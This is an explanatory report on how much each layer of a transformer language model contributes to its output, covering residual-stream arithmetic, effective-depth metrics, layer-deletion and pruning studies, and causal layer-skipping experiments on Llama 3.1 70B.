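# Layer utilisation in transformers: how many layers contribute to the output, and what changes that number

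## What a layer does and what it means for it to contribute

Layer utilisation is the study of how much each layer of a transformer adds to the model's output. Transformers are the neural networks behind ChatGPT, Claude and nearly all other large language models, and they consist mostly of one kind of unit, called a layer, stacked many times. GPT-3 has 96 layers (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*). Kimi K3.1 Pro, one of the strongest open-weight models of late 2026, has 93, of which 69 use one type of attention and 24 use another (Raschka, 2026, *A Few Notable Open-Weight Models This Week*).

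Deeper models generally do better, with diminishing returns. Yet *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (Muhtar, Song and colleagues, 2026) points to a growing number of experiments in which the later layers contribute little, a finding now called the "curse of depth". That claim is hard to assess without a definition of "contribute", which researchers use in several different senses.

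### From token to prediction

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token in the vocabulary has its own vector (a list of numbers), which the model looks up at the start. The vector has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. The model then passes one vector per token through its layers in order, and every layer adds something to each vector.

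Elhage and colleagues call this running vector the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel, because it does no processing of its own. A layer reads from the stream by multiplying it by a weight matrix, and writes to it by adding its result. What a layer writes stays available to all later layers unless one of them removes it by writing the negative.

In this report, a layer is one transformer block with two sublayers. The attention sublayer moves information between tokens. For each token, it computes a set of weights over that token and the ones before it, then adds a weighted mixture of what it reads from their streams. The MLP sublayer (short for multi-layer perceptron, also called the feed-forward sublayer) handles each token separately. It expands the vector, applies a nonlinear function and shrinks the result back to the original width. *Understanding AI from the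 Inside* (2026), a survey of research on model internals, associates attention mainly with routing information and MLPs with transforming it and retrieving facts. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) instead count attention and MLP as separate layers in part of their analysis, and ask whether a normalisation step should count as one too.

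Most current models are Pre-LN transformers, meaning that they normalise the input of each sublayer, which brings the vector to a standard size. Write h(l) for the stream as it enters layer l, counting layers from 0. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, give the equations as follows, with a(l) and m(l) for the outputs of the two sublayers:

```
a(l)   = Attention( Norm( h(l) ) )
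ĥ(l)   = h(l) + a(l)
m(l)   = MLP( Norm( ĥ(l) ) )
h(l+1) = ĥ(l) + m(l)
```

The update of layer l is what it adds to the stream, h(l+1) − h(l), which equals a(l) + m(l). (The older Post-LN design normalises the stream itself after each addition, so the bookkeeping is less simple.) Applying the equations all the way up a stack of L layers gives

```
h(L) = h(0) + the sum of all L updates
```

Each layer adds its own term to this sum, but that term depends on everything below the layer, so changing one term also changes the terms of later layers.

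After the last layer, the model normalises h(L) once more and multiplies it by an output matrix, which yields one score for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

```
y = softmax( Norm( h(L) ) · W_out )
```

The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over many tokens of real text. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so a loss of 2.62 corresponds to a perplexity of about 13.7. Perplexity can be read as the number of equally likely options that would leave the same uncertainty.

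### Three senses of contribution

A layer may change the prediction for the current token or what later layers compute. It may also change what the model computes for later tokens, since attention at those tokens can read what the layer wrote at the current one.

An invented model shows how much these can differ. It has four layers, A to D, and answers only "yes" or "no". Its residual stream holds three numbers, p, q and r, which start at −3, 0 and 0 for every token. The output step uses only p and gives "yes" the probability 1/(1 + e^(−p)). The model has no normalisation.

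- Layer A adds 2 to r.
- Layer B adds 2 to q.
- Layer C adds to p the token's own q, plus the r of the previous token, if there is one.
- Layer D adds 1 to p.

Now run two tokens through the model, and skip one layer at the first token only.

| Layer skipped at token 1 | "Yes" at token 1 | Layer C's update at token 1 | "Yes" at token 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 2 | 88% |
| A | 50% | 2 | 50% |
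| B | 12% | 0 | 88% |
| D | 27% | 2 | 88% |

Layer A affects the second prediction but not the first, so it would look useless to anyone who measured only the prediction at the first token. Layer D matters only for the current token. Layer B feeds layer C, and in this example skipping B also makes the prediction worse. That would not happen if layer D always added whatever brought p to 0. Skipping B would then change the updates of both C and D but leave the first prediction at 50%.

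In every standard transformer, the top layer has no layers above it, and no attention sublayer takes its output as input. It therefore cannot affect later layers, and it can affect later tokens only through the token the model outputs. A low score for these effects is not evidence that the top layer is wasted.

Layers like A also occur in trained models. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, built a task in which each position holds a random number x and a coin flip. Depending on the flip, the correct answer is either x or the sum of sin(10x) over the ten previous positions, so computing sin(10x) for the current position doesn't help with the current answer. Two-layer transformers computed it in the first layer anyway, and the second layer collected the results at later positions. When Wu and colleagues blocked the training signal that runs from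 later answers back to earlier positions, the normalised loss rose from below 0.1 to between 0.97 and 1.26, where 1.26 is the loss of a model that always outputs zero.

On natural text, by contrast, the same blocking did little harm to small GPT-2-style models, which suggests that what helps the current prediction mostly happens to help later ones too. The harm grew with model size and was no longer negligible in the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model.

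Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, traced the training signal in a transformer trained on moves of the board game Othello. They looked at squares whose state doesn't affect which moves are legal next. The signal from the current prediction had no clear effect on how well the model represented those squares (95% interval −4.69 to 2.74), while the signal from later positions had a small positive effect (0.55 to 3.05). A larger effect (2.93 to 9.91) came from the transformer using the same weights at every position, so that a feature that is useful at one position also appears at others. Some of what a layer writes may therefore have no use at the token where it appears.

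Csordás and colleagues found that the upper half of Llama 3.1 70B matters for the current prediction but has little influence on later layers and even less on later tokens. Whether those layers "contribute" therefore depends partly on which of the three senses is meant.

### Five basic tests

Nearly all the evidence on layer utilisation comes from some version of these:

- Compare the update with the stream. Its relative length shows how far the layer moves the stream, and the angle between them hints at what kind of change it is: roughly a right angle for new content, the same direction for strengthening what is there, the opposite direction for erasing it.
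- Skip the layer, by setting h(l+1) equal to h(l), and see what changes further up or in the output.
- Swap two layers. If the loss barely moves, the two are close to interchangeable.
- Replace the layer by a linear map, that is, a single matrix fitted to the layer's recorded inputs and outputs. A small rise in loss means that the layer did little beyond what one matrix can do.
- Read the prediction early, by applying the output step to an intermediate state. This is the logit lens, and it shows how soon the final answer takes shape.

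These methods measure different things. Comparing lengths and angles shows what a layer writes to the stream, but not whether anything later uses it. Length still matters, because normalisation discards the stream's overall size and keeps its direction. An update of length 1, at right angles to a stream of length 10, turns that stream by less than six degrees. The usual explanation for weak later layers builds on this effect, since the stream has grown long by the time it reaches them. The logit lens shows only the current prediction, so layer A in the invented model would appear idle. Skipping a layer can test any of the three senses of contribution, depending on where one measures the damage. Swapping and linear replacement are usually judged by the loss over whole texts, which mixes all three.

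Skipping or swapping a layer gives the layers above it a residual stream unlike any they received in training, so some of the damage may come from the unfamiliar input rather than the loss of the layer's computation. Replacing a nearly linear layer with a matrix does little damage to the output, but deleting the layer entirely might do much more.

### Counting effective layers

An effective layer is one that passes a stated test. The effective depth ratio is the number of effective layers divided by the total number of layers. If a study instead reports a cut-off point, called the effective depth, the ratio is that depth divided by the total. Most tests return a continuous quantity, so these numbers also depend on a threshold for how much a layer must contribute to count as effective.

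The choice of criterion can greatly change how many layers count as contributing. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) tested Qwen2.5-32B, which has 64 layers, on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, to find the layer where the real computation ends and refinement begins. The effective depth was 43 when defined as the layer where updates stop opposing the residual stream and start to reinforce it. With the logit lens, it was 60 when the cut-off was the layer where the distance from the final prediction drops below half its maximum, and 61 when it was the layer where the overlap between the five likeliest tokens and the final five first exceeds 0.3. About a third of the layers therefore only refine the prediction by the first measure, compared with almost none by the logit-lens measures. Hu and colleagues describe their measures as somewhat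 unstable.

Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, arrive at far smaller numbers by comparing whole states of the stream instead of updates. Their formula is

```
D = L / ( 1 + 2 · Σ (1 − k/L) · ρ(k) ),   summed over k = 1 … L−1
```

where ρ(k) is the average similarity, between 0 and 1, of states that lie k layers apart. Models with at least 7 billion parameters and 32 to 64 layers score between 1.15 and 2.30. It would be a bad mistake to conclude that two layers do all the work. The state after 20 layers contains everything that was in the state after 19, so neighbouring states look alike whatever the layers do. Suppose every layer wrote something of equal size and wholly unrelated to the rest. The similarity between the states after i layers and after j layers (with i the smaller) would then be i/j, and the formula would come to 2L/(L + 1), which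 stays below 2 however tall the stack. Gahtan and colleagues make this point themselves and warn against treating a low score as unused depth.

Thresholds can also be strict. Muhtar and colleagues call a layer effective if replacing it with a linear map raises the loss by more than 10%. Their 32-layer model has a perplexity of 13.47, or a loss of about 2.60, so a layer passes only if replacing it pushes the loss above 2.86, a perplexity of roughly 17.5. Their 12-layer model, trained from scratch, has a perplexity of 13.72. A layer can therefore fail the test even if replacing it raises the loss by many times the gap between the 12-layer and 32-layer models. The comparison is a little unfair, since a model trained without the layer would have adapted to its absence, but a layer that fails this test can clearly still be useful.

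The same experiment shows why the count and the ratio need separate names. Muhtar and colleagues trained models with 12, 16, 24 and 32 layers and found 12, 13, 15 and 18 effective layers, respectively. From the shallowest model to the deepest, the count rose by half while the ratio fell from 100% to 56%. The same four models can therefore support both the claim that deeper models use more layers and the claim that they use a smaller share of their layers.

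### What layers cost and what they allow

Every layer adds parameters that need training, storage and computation. Going from 12 layers to 32 in those experiments increased the model from 900 million parameters to 2.3 billion and lowered perplexity by less than 2%. Layers also add running time that extra hardware cannot fully remove, because a layer cannot begin until the one below it has finished. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe this in terms of circuits, where the running time grows with the length of the longest chain of dependent operations, even with a processor for every elementary operation.

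That chain also limits what a model can work out on a single token, because information only travels upwards within one pass. To get a result from a high layer back to a low one, the model has to write out a token and read it in again, as it does in a chain of thought (the intermediate reasoning that many models write before an answer). *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) analyses this limit for two problems, recognising regular languages (a formal model of keeping track of a changing state) and deciding whether two points in a network are connected. Under standard conjectures in complexity theory, no transformer of fixed depth can solve either problem for inputs of every length, but a depth that grows with the logarithm of the input length is enough. A transformer can also make up for fixed depth by writing intermediate steps. *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026)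 reports that a transformer of constant depth can simulate any Boolean circuit of size T if it can write T such steps.

Safety researchers care about the limit because people can read a chain of thought and cannot easily read a residual stream. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, estimate the number of elementary steps in a row that a standard transformer can take without writing text as

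```
L · ( 4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17 )
```

for L layers, width d and a text of S tokens, where the brackets mean rounding up. With a width of 8,192 and a text of 131,072 tokens, each layer accounts for 86 steps. Doubling the width adds four to that, while doubling the number of layers doubles the total. By this measure depth has grown slowly in open-weight models over recent years, with Kimi K3 as a recent exception, and OpenAI's chief scientist has said that the company's frontier models are within a factor of two of GPT-4.

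The number of layers limits how many steps a model can compute in sequence, but a model comes close to that limit only if its later layers build on earlier ones. If the top 45 layers of a 90-layer model each drew on the lower half but not on one another, no chain of dependent layers would be longer than 46, however much each of those 45 improved the prediction.

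## Deleting layers from trained models

The crudest test of a layer is to delete it from a trained model and see what the model can still do. The layer is then missing at every token, so any drop in performance reflects all three senses of contribution together. In 2024, two groups deleted a quarter to a half of the layers of well-known language models with little loss on popular exams, but later experiments mostly suggest that the deleted layers weren't useless.

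### Image networks as ensembles

Layer deletion experiments predate the transformer. In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) deleted blocks from trained image-recognition networks without retraining them. Like transformers, these residual networks add each block's output to a running state. The main network had 54 blocks, or 110 layers by that field's count. Deleting a single block made no noticeable difference unless it was one of the few that shrink the image. In a 15-layer VGG network, an older design in which each layer receives only the previous layer's output, deleting any one layer reduced accuracy to chance.

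To explain the difference, Veit and colleagues wrote out the whole computation. For three blocks f1, f2 and f3 and an input y0, the output is

```
y3 = y0 + f1(y0) + f2( y0 + f1(y0) ) + f3( y0 + f1(y0) + f2( y0 + f1(y0) ) )
```

Data can go through or around each block of a residual network, so n blocks give 2ⁿ routes. Deleting a block removes half of them, whereas deleting a VGG layer removes the only route. With 10 blocks deleted, the network still had 2⁴⁴ routes and misclassified only about 20% of the images. The error rose smoothly as more blocks were deleted or swapped, and ensembles (groups of models whose outputs are averaged) degrade in the same gradual way. Most of the training signal came through routes 10 to 34 layers long, and longer routes carried little of it. These results suggest that a very deep residual network behaves like an ensemble of shallow ones.

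Counting routes makes the argument look stronger than it is. The formula above has four terms, not eight, and f3 receives the combined output of everything below it as a single input. Its output would split into separate routes only if f3 were linear. The ensemble also changes during training. Littwin and Wolf (2016), in *The Loss Surface of Residual Networks*, found that routes shorter than half the network dominate at first, but the balance later shifts to longer ones.

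### Half the layers of Llama 2 70B

Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, brought the experiment to large language models. They reasoned that if the residual stream hardly changes across a block of layers, the layer above the block will receive nearly its usual input once the block is gone. Their procedure was:

1. Choose the number of layers to delete, n.
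2. Run ordinary text through the model. For every possible starting layer l, measure the angular distance between the stream entering layer l and the stream entering layer l + n.
3. Delete the n layers with the smallest distance between their two ends.
4. Optionally, repair ("heal") the model with a little fine-tuning.

The angular distance is

```
d = (1/π) · arccos( h(l) · h(l+n) / ( |h(l)| |h(l+n)| ) )
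```

at the last token of a text, averaged over many texts. It is 0 for two states that point the same way, 0.5 for states at right angles and 1 for opposite ones. A cosine of 0.95, for instance, means an angle of 18 degrees and a distance of 0.10.

For the repair, Gromov and colleagues used QLoRA, which compresses the model's weights and trains only small matrices added to them. They used 164 or 328 million tokens of web text, little enough for each experiment to fit on one graphics card. The main exam was MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects with four options each, so that guessing earns 25%. Accuracy stayed nearly flat as the share of deleted layers grew, and then fell suddenly to the guessing level:

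| Model family | Share of layers deleted when MMLU collapses |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7B to 70B) | 45–55% |
| Mistral 7B | 35% |
| Phi-2 | 25% |
| Qwen (first generation) | 20% |

The smallest distances were usually among the deeper layers, although blocks that included the very last layer had some of the largest. Gromov and colleagues therefore also tried a simpler rule that ignores the distances and deletes layers backwards from the second-to-last. This did badly without fine-tuning but nearly matched choosing layers by distance once the model was fine-tuned. They concluded that fine-tuning repairs the connection between the remaining layers rather than teaching the model anything new.

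After repair, the loss on web text rose slowly and steadily as more layers were removed, with no jump at the point where MMLU scores collapsed. Some ability was therefore declining long before MMLU scores dropped. To find out which, Gromov and colleagues also tested the pruned Llama 2 70B on HellaSwag and on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems. Both scores fell as soon as any layers were removed.

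Gromov and colleagues considered that deep layers might be needed either for harder computations or whenever the model has to write many tokens before its answer. MMLU scores with a written chain of thought stayed flat under pruning, which favours the first explanation. They call this initial evidence that shallow layers hold knowledge while deeper ones may serve reasoning. The evidence is thin because it comes from one model, which scored only about 43% on MMLU with a chain of thought, compared with 69% without. HellaSwag is also an odd test of reasoning, as it only involves choosing which of four endings fits a passage.

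### ShortGPT and Block Influence

Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, scored layers one at a time. Their Block Influence is one minus the cosine between the stream before and after a layer, averaged over tokens:

```
BI(l) = 1 − average of  h(l) · h(l+1) / ( |h(l)| |h(l+1)| )
```

Suppose a layer adds an update of length 2 at right angles to a stream of length 10. The new stream has length √(100 + 4), about 10.2, so the cosine is 10/10.2, or 0.981, and the layer scores 0.019. If the stream had length 2, the same update would score 0.293, fifteen times as much. Block Influence therefore depends heavily on the stream's existing length. It also gives a score of zero to an update of any size that points exactly along the stream, even though lengthening the stream weakens every later update.

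Men and colleagues deleted the lowest-scoring layers, regardless of position, without retraining. Removing 10 of Llama 2 13B's 40 layers lowered its MMLU score from 55.0 to 54.7 (the paper's introduction gives the score after deletion as 52.2). Mamba, which doesn't use attention, also tolerated deletion, keeping about 90% of its average score with a quarter of its layers removed, but RWKV, another non-transformer, kept only 73%.

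The same experiments found much larger losses on other measures. When Men and colleagues deleted 9 of 32 layers from a compressed Llama 2 7B, its MMLU score barely changed (43.2 to 43.4), but its perplexity rose from 8.0 to 40.8. On XSum, which asks for a one-sentence summary of a news article, the uncompressed 7B model fell from 19.4 to 0.7 after a similar deletion, although the 13B model kept most of its score. Men and colleagues suspect that errors accumulate as the model generates text. This is plausible because even a 1% chance of a ruinous error at each token would leave only 22% of 150-token answers without one.

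Deep layers generally contributed little, but the last layer was an exception. Deleting it from Llama 2 7B raised perplexity from 7.6 to 13.4. Nearly all of that increase came from deleting its MLP; deleting only its attention raised perplexity to 7.65. Men and colleagues think the final MLP works as part of the output step.

### Tests on newer models

Models released after Llama 2 (2023) have tolerated layer deletion less well. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) deleted a quarter of the layers from three of these models, then fine-tuned all remaining weights on GSM8K training problems with solutions generated by the intact model. These conditions favoured recovery because the training problems were similar to the test problems. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 79.3% to 0.9% after the deletion and recovered to 51.5% at best. Qwen2.5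 7B fell from 89.4% to 2.1% and recovered to 65.2%. Mistral 7B, which originally scored 46.1%, recovered to only 11.3%.

Some of that initial collapse must have been damage that training could repair, but the remaining gap isn't only due to errors in long answers. Shrestha and colleagues also tested sums such as (7 + 5) − 6, where the answer is a single digit and the model has to produce only one token. Average accuracy over three model families fell from 72.5% to 29%, and fine-tuning on general instructions raised it to 51.1%. Even much heavier retraining may not be enough. A version of Llama 3.1 8B with half its layers removed and about 94 billion tokens of further training scored only 23.9% on GSM8K, roughly half the original's score. Shrestha and colleagues treat that case as suggestive, because the choice of layers and the training data differed from their own.

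The choice of which layers to delete also matters a great deal. In *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove*, Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026) compared several rules for choosing 8 of the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B to delete. They repaired every resulting model in the same way, replacing each run of deleted layers with a fitted matrix.

| Rule for choosing the 8 layers | Perplexity | Average of five multiple-choice tests | MMLU |
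|---|---|---|---|
| (No deletion) | 13.7 | 72.4% | 68.4% |
| Lowest Block Influence | 39.4 | 59.5% | 67.1% |
| Lowest perplexity after repair | 22.6 | 55.4% | 27.0% |
| Best fit to practice questions for the five tests | 34.6 | 61.2% | 48.4% |

Block Influence selects eight late layers, and removing them barely lowers the MMLU score but makes the model much worse at predicting Wikipedia text. Searching for the eight layers whose removal keeps perplexity lowest selects middle layers instead. The resulting model predicts Wikipedia text better, but its MMLU score is close to chance. A failure to follow the answer format doesn't fully explain that score, because the model still puts at least 80% of its probability on the four answer letters.

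The 2024 method can also fail. Su and colleagues tried it on Qwen3.8-27B, a 2026 model with 64 layers, three quarters of which use linear attention, which needs less compute. They chose a block by the cosine similarity between its input and output, much as Gromov and colleagues did, and this selected the model's first layers. Deleting 16 layers lowered the MMLU score from 83.5% to 24.1%. The best of the other selections they tested scored 57.6%. They didn't run a search aimed at MMLU on this model. One might have done better, since on Qwen3-14B such a search deleted a quarter of the layers and lowered the score only from 80.8% to 75.1%.

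Similarity between layers is a poor guide to which ones can be deleted in more ordinary models too. *No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026) compared ways of finding the most expendable layer of Qwen3-8B. Under a standard measure of similarity between two layers' representations, the best candidate was layer 7, and deleting it raised perplexity by 9.6%. When the test was instead how much the predictions changed after two layers' weights were swapped, the best candidate was layer 17, and deleting it raised perplexity by only 2.5%.

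### Deletions do not add up

So far the question has been which layers to delete. A further problem arises when single-layer results are used to predict what happens to several layers at once. Write Δ(S) for the rise in loss after deleting a set of layers S. If deletions were independent, then for any two layers i and j

```
Δ({i, j}) = Δ({i}) + Δ({j})
```

Suppose layers 20 and 21 both write the same fact to the residual stream, and a later layer needs only one copy. Deleting either layer does no harm, but deleting both loses the fact. A test that removes one layer at a time would make both look redundant.

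Su and colleagues tested whether the damage from deleting several layers equals the sum of the damage from deleting each separately. They grouped layers in twos and deleted every combination of up to six groups (four in the largest model), producing about 53,000 pruned models from four models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Deleting any one of a few groups, usually including the first ones, more than doubled perplexity. Among the remaining groups, deleting two nearby ones did more damage than the sum of deleting each alone. The excess shrank with distance and was close to zero beyond about ten layers. When six groups were deleted, the actual damage differed from the sum by an average of 50% of the actual damage in Qwen3-1.7B and 25% in Llama 3.1 8B.

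Deleting layers gives the upper layers an unfamiliar stream, which could cause part of the excess. To test this, Su and colleagues replaced each deleted group with its average update, which restores the stream's usual position without the computation. The excess remained, so they attribute it to lost computation. Neighbouring layers that do similar work, like layers 20 and 21 above, may explain some of it. In two of the four models, groups with more similar updates had a larger excess even at equal distance, but in the other two this relation was weak or absent.

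Deleting layers together can also raise the loss less than expected. In *Accordion* (2026), deleting sets of three, six or nine layers raised the loss by 0.15 to 1.03 times the sum of the increases from deleting each layer alone. For layers 10 and 11, the joint increase was about half the sum, while for layers 9 and 10 it was almost exactly equal to the sum. All these effects were tiny, at most 0.024 in loss, but they make it hard to apply a standard correction to single-layer results. Counting effective layers by testing them one by one could therefore underestimate or overestimate how many the model needs.

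Repairing the model after deletion also changes which layers are best to delete. In Su and colleagues' experiments without repair, when four or more groups were deleted, the best single continuous block had 18% to 588% higher perplexity than the best scattered selection. When they replaced each run of deleted layers with a fitted matrix, the best selection became one block, or one block plus a separate run. A single matrix replaces the whole block, so it can absorb much of what the layers did jointly. This may be part of why continuous blocks worked so well for Gromov and colleagues, although they repaired by fine-tuning.

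When Su and colleagues deleted the layers their search had chosen and left out the matrix, perplexity was about four times as high. "Removable" layers in such experiments can therefore still contribute to the output, but a substitute that takes little compute can do much of what they did.

### The yardstick can matter more than the search

Choosing which layers to delete requires a calibration set-up, which consists of some text and a score for judging the pruned model. *Rethinking Layer Redundancy* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tested seven search methods under two set-ups on Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, deleting seven or nine layers without repair. One set-up minimised perplexity on web text, and the other maximised the margin by which the model favoured correct over incorrect answers to common-sense questions.

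Changing the set-up moved perplexity by a factor of ten to a thousand or more, while changing the search method usually moved it by a factor of less than ten. In the most extreme case, the simplest search deleted nine layers from Qwen3-8B, and average perplexity over three collections of text rose from 16 in the intact model to 32 under the first set-up and 54,071 under the second. Yet the two pruned models had almost the same average accuracy on six multiple-choice tests, 54.7% and 53.3%. A model can apparently lose nearly all ability to predict ordinary text and still do better than chance on such tests, so they are not very demanding.

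The calibration set-up changed average accuracy by at most 5.76 points, while the search method changed it by up to 7.51. The study's claim that calibration matters more than search therefore holds for perplexity but not for accuracy. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that they changed the text and the score together, so their effects can't be separated. They used one random seed per condition.

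When the seven methods each deleted seven layers from Qwen3-8B to minimise perplexity, they chose 19 different layers in total, and no layer appeared on all seven lists. They agreed more on the Llama models. If redundancy were a fixed property of particular layers, methods with the same goal should keep finding the same ones. A better search may still help when there is a repair. Su and colleagues found that leaving the repair out of the search raised the final perplexity by 19% on average.

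### Different tasks, different layers

Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, deleted one layer at a time and varied how they tested the model. They first gave Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B the same MMLU questions in different formats. When they compared the probabilities that the model assigned to the possible answers, only the earliest layers mattered much. When the model had to write its answer, deleting middle and deep layers also hurt performance, so the difference comes from how the model had to answer.

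The task mattered just as much. In Llama 3.1 8B, looking up a value stored under a key in the prompt depended almost entirely on the first few layers, where deleting a single layer could lower the score by 80 percentage points. HellaSwag also relied on early layers, losing up to 30 points when one was deleted and almost none when the deleted layer was in the middle or later. Gromov and colleagues saw HellaSwag scores fall with any pruning at all, but the two results can both be right because they deleted blocks of layers from an 80-layer model, while Song and colleagues deleted single layers from a 32-layer one. The effect of deleting several layers together isn't the sum of the effects of deleting each one alone.

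Deleting any one of several layers of Qwen3-8B, including layers 6, 23 and 35, lowered its GSM8K score by more than 50 points. Song and colleagues conclude that reasoning relies on middle and deep layers. Their results for Llama 3.1 8B fit this less well, because deleting early and middle layers caused the worst losses. Layer 35 is also a doubtful example of deep reasoning, because it is the last layer of Qwen3-8B and may matter more for turning a finished result into the right token.

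Removing a single attention head from layer 35 (one of 32 parallel units in its attention sublayer) lowered the GSM8K score by about 60 points. Men and colleagues had removed the entire attention sublayer from the last layer of Llama 2 7B, which raised perplexity by less than 1%. The two experiments used different models as well as different measures, but judging by perplexity alone, there would have been no reason to keep the Llama sublayer.

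## Skipping a layer in Llama 3.1 70B and following the effect

Testing a model after deleting a layer shows how much worse the model performs, but not whether later layers needed that layer's output or the layer acted on the prediction directly. Csordás and colleagues separated these cases by skipping one layer at a time and recording how the update of every later layer changed.

Their main model was Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers. They repeated the main tests on the 8B and 405B versions and on three Qwen 3 models, and the final version of the paper by Csordás and colleagues adds the OLMo 2 family. Most results come from ten random GSM8K problems. They chose maths partly because earlier studies had found it more sensitive to missing layers than other tasks. Multi-step problems also ought to need layers that build on one another, because a model can't use an intermediate result before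 some layer has computed it. If late layers don't build on one another even here, it is harder to blame the choice of task. (In separate tests, harder questions didn't shift the work to later layers either.)

### Size and direction of the updates

Before skipping anything, Csordás and colleagues compared each layer's update with the stream it joins. Write u(l) for the update of layer l, that is, h(l+1) − h(l). The two measures are

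```
relative size = |u(l)| / |h(l)|
cosine        = u(l) · h(l) / ( |u(l)| |h(l)| )
```

In Llama 3.1 70B, the size of each sublayer's update relative to the residual stream stays fairly steady through the first half of the layers, drops sharply near the middle and rises again only in the last few. The drop is steepest for the attention sublayers. Late updates may still be large in absolute terms, because their relative size falls whenever the stream grows faster than they do. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, studied smaller, older models and found that the absolute length of MLP outputs grows with depth and peaks in the final layers.

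Suppose the stream is (4, 0). An update of (0, 1) has a cosine of 0 with the stream and writes something new. An update of (−1, 0) has a cosine of −1 and erases a quarter of what is there, while (1, 0) has a cosine of 1 and strengthens it. An update of (−1, 1) both erases and writes, but its cosine of −0.71 reflects only the erasing. Csordás and colleagues note this limitation. They also note that models may pack more features into the stream than it has dimensions. The features would then overlap, so a negative cosine would not necessarily mean that the layer erases any particular one.

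In Llama 3.1 70B the cosine starts near zero, which is consistent with the first layer mainly gathering context from neighbouring tokens. It is then mostly positive for a while, and mostly negative for the rest of the first half. Near the middle it switches abruptly to positive, at about the layer where the relative size drops. The other Llama and Qwen models show a similar pattern.

Block Influence would not detect this switch between erasing and strengthening features, because the states before and after a layer are nearly parallel at almost every depth.

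The drop in relative size is less consistent across models than the change of sign. The relative size of late updates drops less in Qwen 3 14B than in the Llama models. In Qwen 3 32B, the late layers have larger relative updates than the early ones, so judged by relative size alone, the model uses all its layers.

### The causal intervention

Neither measure shows whether anything later depends on an update. To find out, Csordás and colleagues used the following procedure:

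1. Run a prompt through the model and record the stream entering and leaving every layer.
2. Run the same prompt again but skip layer s, so that the stream leaves layer s exactly as it entered. Record the stream again.
3. For every layer l above s, compare its update in the two runs.

With ū(l) for the update in the second run, the pairwise causal effect is

```
C(s,l) = | u(l) − ū(l) | / | u(l) |
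```

Suppose layer l normally adds (3, 4), an update of length 5, but adds (3, 1) when layer s is skipped. The difference is (0, 3), which has length 3, so C(s,l) is 3/5, or 0.6. A score of 0 means that layer l's update did not change. A layer that added nothing after the skip would score 1, and one that added the exact opposite, (−3, −4), would score 2. The paper's colour maps cap the scores at 1, so they don't distinguish those last two cases.

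The formula divides by the length of the normal update, so a layer that writes little can score as high as one that writes a lot. A high score therefore shows that skipping layer s changed layer l's update a lot relative to its normal length, but not that the change mattered for the output.

An 80-layer model has 3,160 pairs of layers, and each pair gets a separate score at every token. Csordás and colleagues kept only each pair's largest score across all tokens and prompts, because some late layers might be needed only rarely, for deep computations. Suppose that skipping layer s changes layer l's update by 90% at one token in a thousand and by 1% at the rest. The mean score would be about 0.011, which would suggest almost no dependence, while the maximum would be 0.9.

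Taking the maximum makes low scores more convincing than high ones. A low maximum means that no token in the ten problems showed a large effect, whereas a high one could come from a single odd token. The maxima for different pairs may also come from different tokens, so high values of C(10, 30) and C(30, 50) wouldn't show that layer 10 affects layer 50 through layer 30. Muhtar and colleagues later averaged such effects into one causal score per layer.

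### Current and later tokens

Skipping a layer at every token mixes its effect on the current token with its effect on later ones. Csordás and colleagues therefore ran a second version of the test, in which they picked a random position in the text, skipped layer s only up to that position, and measured changes only after it. Layer s works normally at those later tokens, so any change there must have come through attention.

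They also measured the change in the prediction itself, as the length of the difference between the two lists of output probabilities. In Llama 3.1 70B, the two halves of the model compare as follows:

| Effect of skipping one layer | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| Updates of later layers, at any token | Strong | Weak |
| Updates of later layers, at later tokens only | Strong | Almost none, apart from a few layers near the top |
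| Predictions at any token | Strong | About equally strong |
| Predictions at later tokens only | Strong | Much weaker |

A late layer changes the prediction at the token where it runs, but hardly changes what other layers do there or at later tokens. The abstract's statement that late layers have a much smaller effect on "output predictions" holds only for later tokens. Nearly all 80 layers count as effective when judged by their effect on the prediction, but only about half clearly do when judged by their effect on later tokens. Csordás and colleagues set no threshold, so these figures are estimates read from colour maps and bar charts.

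The equal strength in the third row depends partly on the measure. Suppose that skipping a layer lowers one token's score by 2, and that only one other token is in contention. If the two were tied before the skip, the first token's probability falls from 50% to 12%, and the measured change is 0.54. If the first token started at 99.9%, its probability falls only to 99.3%, and the measured change is 0.009. Taking the maximum over all tokens therefore selects near-ties, where even a modest change in score has a large effect. Late layers can match early ones on this measure even if they affect a typical token less.

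Both runs also use the same fixed text, so skipping a layer cannot affect later tokens by changing which token the model outputs. The experiment therefore measures only what late layers pass on inside the model.

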